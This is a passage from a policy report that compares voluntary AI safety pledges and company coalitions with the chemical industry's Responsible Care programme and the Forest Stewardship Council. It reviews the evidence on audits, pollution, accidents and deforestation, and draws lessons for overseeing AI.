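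All six companies in the 2026 accord except xAI had made the 2023 commitments. The accord improves on those commitments in one respect, because it is easy to verify that a company has hired an auditor by a fixed date. Unless the companies publish the auditors' reports, it will be much harder to establish whether the auditors found anything and what the companies did about it.

### Clubs of companies

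The Frontier Model Forum is narrower still, since only companies belong to it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It has helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research and has published technical reports on how to test models for dangerous abilities. In 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

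That agreement shows why a small group can be useful. Suppose one company discovers a way of phrasing requests that makes most chatbots explain how to culture a dangerous virus. If it told five competitors in confidence instead of publishing the discovery, they could fix their models before attackers learned the method. A coalition with hundreds of members could hardly keep such a secret, and many of them would have no model to fix. The small group's members also know how the systems work, so they can fix a problem quickly once warned.

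But outsiders can't see how many warnings the Forum's members exchange or whether anyone acts on them. The Forum can't stop a member from releasing a model, and competition law limits what rival companies may agree to. It is therefore easier to credit the Forum with its published research than with any effect on its members' decisions.

Safety pledges can remain secret even when a government is involved. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed with the Trump administration on a voluntary framework for government review of advanced models. The administration decided not to publish it, so the public can't see which models it covers or what thresholds apply, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Complaints from smaller developers recall Stigler's warning about rules that suit established firms, since a small company can't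 prepare for a threshold that only its larger rivals know. Some secrecy may be justified, because a published threshold could help a developer stay just below it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also discussed a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organisation, but it writes rules, inspects firms, fines them and can expel people from the industry. An AI body with similar powers could do far more than the Frontier Model Forum.

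But FINRA's strength comes largely from the law. Most American brokerages that deal with the public have to belong to it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and supervises its work. If three AI companies set up a similar body without that legal backing, a member that faced a heavy fine could resign, and developers that never joined could ignore the rules. Streeck and Schmitter's point about the threat of state intervention applies here too. The companies could match FINRA's expertise and speed by themselves, but they would need Congress to make membership compulsory and provide an outside supervisor.

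## Older industry coalitions in chemicals and forestry

Since about 1990, chemical and forestry companies have worked under pledges comparable to the AI ones, and researchers have years of data on the pollution and forest loss that followed. They can also compare members with non-members to estimate what would have happened without the coalitions.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. During the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the main US trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to join. Only companies belong to Responsible Care, so it is closer to the Frontier Model Forum than to a multistakeholder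 coalition.

Members accepted ten principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices. The codes set no targets for what these practices should achieve. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving a figure. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, much as signatories of the Seoul commitments set their own thresholds for risk. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

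### Pollution and accidents

King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, the federal register where US factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

Because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, King and Lenox weighted each one by the size of spill that companies must report. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound limit counted as much as 5,000 pounds of one with a 5,000-pound limit. They then compared each facility with others of its kind:

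relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from the facility's size and line of business

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of the programme. In the simpler analysis, members also improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. However, that method relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Neither analysis found that members improved faster. The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over those years, so without a comparison group the programme would have looked like a success.

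Self-selection makes such comparisons difficult. A programme will look worse than it is if companies join because they are struggling to cut pollution, and better than it is if they join because they already plan to cut it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this problem with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001.

The researchers looked for reasons a company might join the coalition that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. An earlier version of their work, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, uses Dow Chemical as an example. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, membership becomes cheaper for the whole company, because Dow must do some of the work anyway. That pressure doesn't directly clean up Dow's plant in Louisiana, so researchers can use conditions at other plants to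 estimate how membership affects pollution at the Louisiana plant. The method fails if Dow copies cleaner technology from one plant to the other.

By this estimate, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants owned by non-members. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset between three and four years of that decline. The earlier version, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, found no reduction on average and increases of 7 to 9 percent in only a few analyses. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased pollution.

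King and Lenox suggest that a safety programme could do harm because membership can act as a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike, so the bad ones face less pressure. Results from 33/50, a separate US government scheme in which companies promised to reduce emissions of 17 chemicals, offer some support for this. Penn State's *Public pressure influences whether companies reduce their environmental impact* describes an analysis of 8,670 plants in which only the major polluters in the scheme cut emissions more than non-participants did. Smaller polluters attracted less scrutiny, and some increased their emissions.

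Responsible Care did better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69 percent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both estimates show a benefit, but its size is uncertain.

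A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion injures a company's own workers and destroys its own equipment, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran put the losses from US chemical accidents at $3 billion to $5 billion a year.

### The effect of compulsory outside audits

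The association introduced compulsory outside certification in 2005 and required every member to complete its first audits by the end of 2007. Andrew King, writing for the Tuck School of Business, cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping the programme "achieve its promise", but the later evidence is less encouraging.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 member and non-member plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found that certification had no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Li and colleagues measured the effect of adding certification to membership, not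 the effect of membership itself, so their result doesn't contradict the earlier finding on accidents.

A preliminary draft of the emissions study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), helps to explain the result. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, not whether its emissions were low, so a company with modest goals and tidy records could pass. Certification also had less to add over time, because government rules covered 13 percent of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002. The draft did find hints of a benefit in 2009 and 2010, so the audits may have needed more time.

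Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, recommended tripartism for the industry, but the association instead brought in accredited auditing firms, which have no say in its rules. Nearly 1,200 facilities now undergo audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024). The Council reports that members' emissions of sulphur oxides have fallen by 45 percent since 2017, while their hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2 percent, with 14 percent more facilities reporting. The report gives no figures for non-members, so neither trend shows the programme's effect.

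### Chamber voting in the Forest Stewardship Council

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) is a true multistakeholder coalition. It began in 1993, after governments had failed to agree on a forest treaty. Companies that meet the FSC's standards can sell their wood under its label, and outside auditors inspect the forests every year.

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) has more than 1,000 members, each belonging to a social, environmental or economic chamber. Each chamber has a third of the votes, regardless of its size, according to FSC's *Governance*. Within each chamber, members from richer countries (the Global North) hold half the votes and members from poorer countries (the Global South) hold the other half. A hundred new timber companies could therefore join without increasing industry's share of the votes.

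According to FSC's *Voting at the GA 2025*, a motion needs a majority in every chamber and two-thirds of all votes. More than half of each chamber's voting power must also be present. The table shows three invented motions on which everyone votes.

| Motion | Social | Environmental | Economic | Overall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban a pesticide | 90% for | 90% for | 40% for | 73% for | Fails, no economic majority |
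| Change the audit rules | 60% for | 60% for | 60% for | 60% for | Fails, below two-thirds |
| Protect more old forest | 75% for | 75% for | 51% for | 67% for | Passes |

No single company has a veto, so Underdal's law, under which the most reluctant member sets the limit, doesn't apply. A stricter rule needs the support of about half the economic chamber, and companies can't weaken an existing rule unless the environmental and social chambers agree. Among the AI coalitions, the Partnership on AI comes closest to this arrangement, with a board divided equally between companies and nonprofits.

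### The FSC's effect on forests

Studies of forest certification face the same self-selection problem as studies of the chemical industry. *Inviting oversight*, which uses data from the Brazilian Amazon for 2001 to 2019, found that certified forests differed systematically from other forests designated for sustainable management. A company may seek a certificate for a remote forest that nobody was going to clear.

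The better studies therefore compare changes over time. Suppose yearly forest loss falls from 2 to 1.2 percent in a certified area, and from 2 to 1.5 percent in a similar uncertified area. Certification then accounts for an estimated 0.3 percentage points of the 0.8-point drop.

Estimates of this kind vary by country. In Indonesia, certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008, and air pollution became less common, but certification also increased the number of small gaps in the forest. In Mexico, which has many certified forests, researchers could not detect an effect on deforestation. A third approach compared one certified forest in each of three tropical landscapes with a weighted mix of uncertified forests that had previously followed the same trend. All three certified forests lost less tree cover in 2012, though in one case the difference could have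 been due to chance.

Measurements of forest cover also miss some benefits of certification. Logging roads let hunters into remote areas, so certified companies close old roads, ban the transport of wild meat and send out rangers. *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* reports a benefit that satellite images of the trees would not show.

Critics accept that the FSC lets different groups write standards together on fairly equal terms, but argue that it has not transformed commercial forestry or stopped tropical deforestation. They blame market forces and unequal resources. Timber companies that disliked the FSC's rules could turn to rival labels, some of which at first required little more than measuring and record-keeping. The FSC's supervision was limited, with three managers overseeing the auditors behind more than 22,000 certificates in 2011. Some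 environmental groups left, which reduced the credibility that had made the FSC's label valuable.

Equal votes inside a coalition give its members no control over companies outside it. But stopping tropical deforestation is a very demanding standard for judging a timber label, because farmers clear much of the forest. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) has probably done some good in some places compared with having no certification, but it has done little relative to the size of the problem.

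### The review of 40 initiatives

MSI Integrity reviewed 40 coalitions in 2020, including the FSC. To qualify, a coalition needed a governing body with several kinds of stakeholders, international standards that affected human rights, and a way to check that members complied. Responsible Care would not have qualified, because only companies govern it.

MSI Integrity looked at each coalition's influence, participation, standards, monitoring, remedies for victims and results. Of the coalitions that monitored compliance and were reviewed on this point, only half published their monitoring reports. Almost a third had no procedure for complaints from people whose rights a member had violated. Only five of the 20 oldest had directly measured their effects on such people in the previous five years. MSI Integrity concluded that these coalitions were "not fit" for protecting human rights and that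 governments should not treat them as a substitute for regulation.

Bennett Freeman co-founded the Global Network Initiative, the only technology coalition in the review. In an article for Harvard Law School, Freeman replied that the coalitions were meant to supplement governments that could not or would not act, and that it was premature to write them off. Proving that a coalition prevented an abuse is also hard, because nobody can observe an abuse that didn't happen.

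Freeman had a stake in the answer but admitted serious faults, such as the lack of trade unions on the board of a coalition for workers' rights. The two sides agree that voluntary standards need law alongside them, and differ mainly on whether the coalitions are worth repairing. The review can't settle that, because a coalition may have had good effects that it never measured, although the lack of evidence after 20 years is itself a failing.

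### Lessons for AI

The White House accord requires each company to hire an auditor to assess its internal controls. This requirement resembles the certification that made no measurable difference in the chemical industry. Confirming that a company has a procedure for testing models does not establish that the models are safe. An audit would be more useful if it also covered the test results and whether the company acted on them.

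Outsiders also need data to check an industry. King and Lenox could study the chemical industry because the law made factories publish their emissions, and they warn that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI companies send much of the comparable information to regulators in confidence or don't report it at all.

An AI coalition could also adopt chamber voting, with one chamber for companies, another for groups concerned with catastrophic risks and a third for groups concerned with rights. Companies could not then sacrifice one kind of safety to satisfy supporters of the other. But a leading developer could still leave, and few customers would stop using its products because it lacked a label.

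Comparing members with non-members will be harder in AI. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in industries with few firms, almost all of them tend to join a programme at once. This has already happened with several AI pledges.

The largest difference is that AI catastrophes would be too rare for researchers to measure a pledge's effect by counting them. The accident study could detect an effect because chemical plants had dozens of accidents a year. Researchers could use similar methods for some harms to rights, such as discrimination by hiring software, because these also happen often. Suppose six AI companies each have a 1 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of ten years without one would be 55 percent, or 74 percent if a pledge halved the risk. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the pledge had worked.

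The US nuclear power industry is a closer parallel. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspected members' plants and twice passed its assessments to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, regulation limited competition between them, and the regulator could punish those that ignored the institute's advice. AI also has few leading developers, but they compete fiercely, and most of their pledges have no regulator to enforce them.
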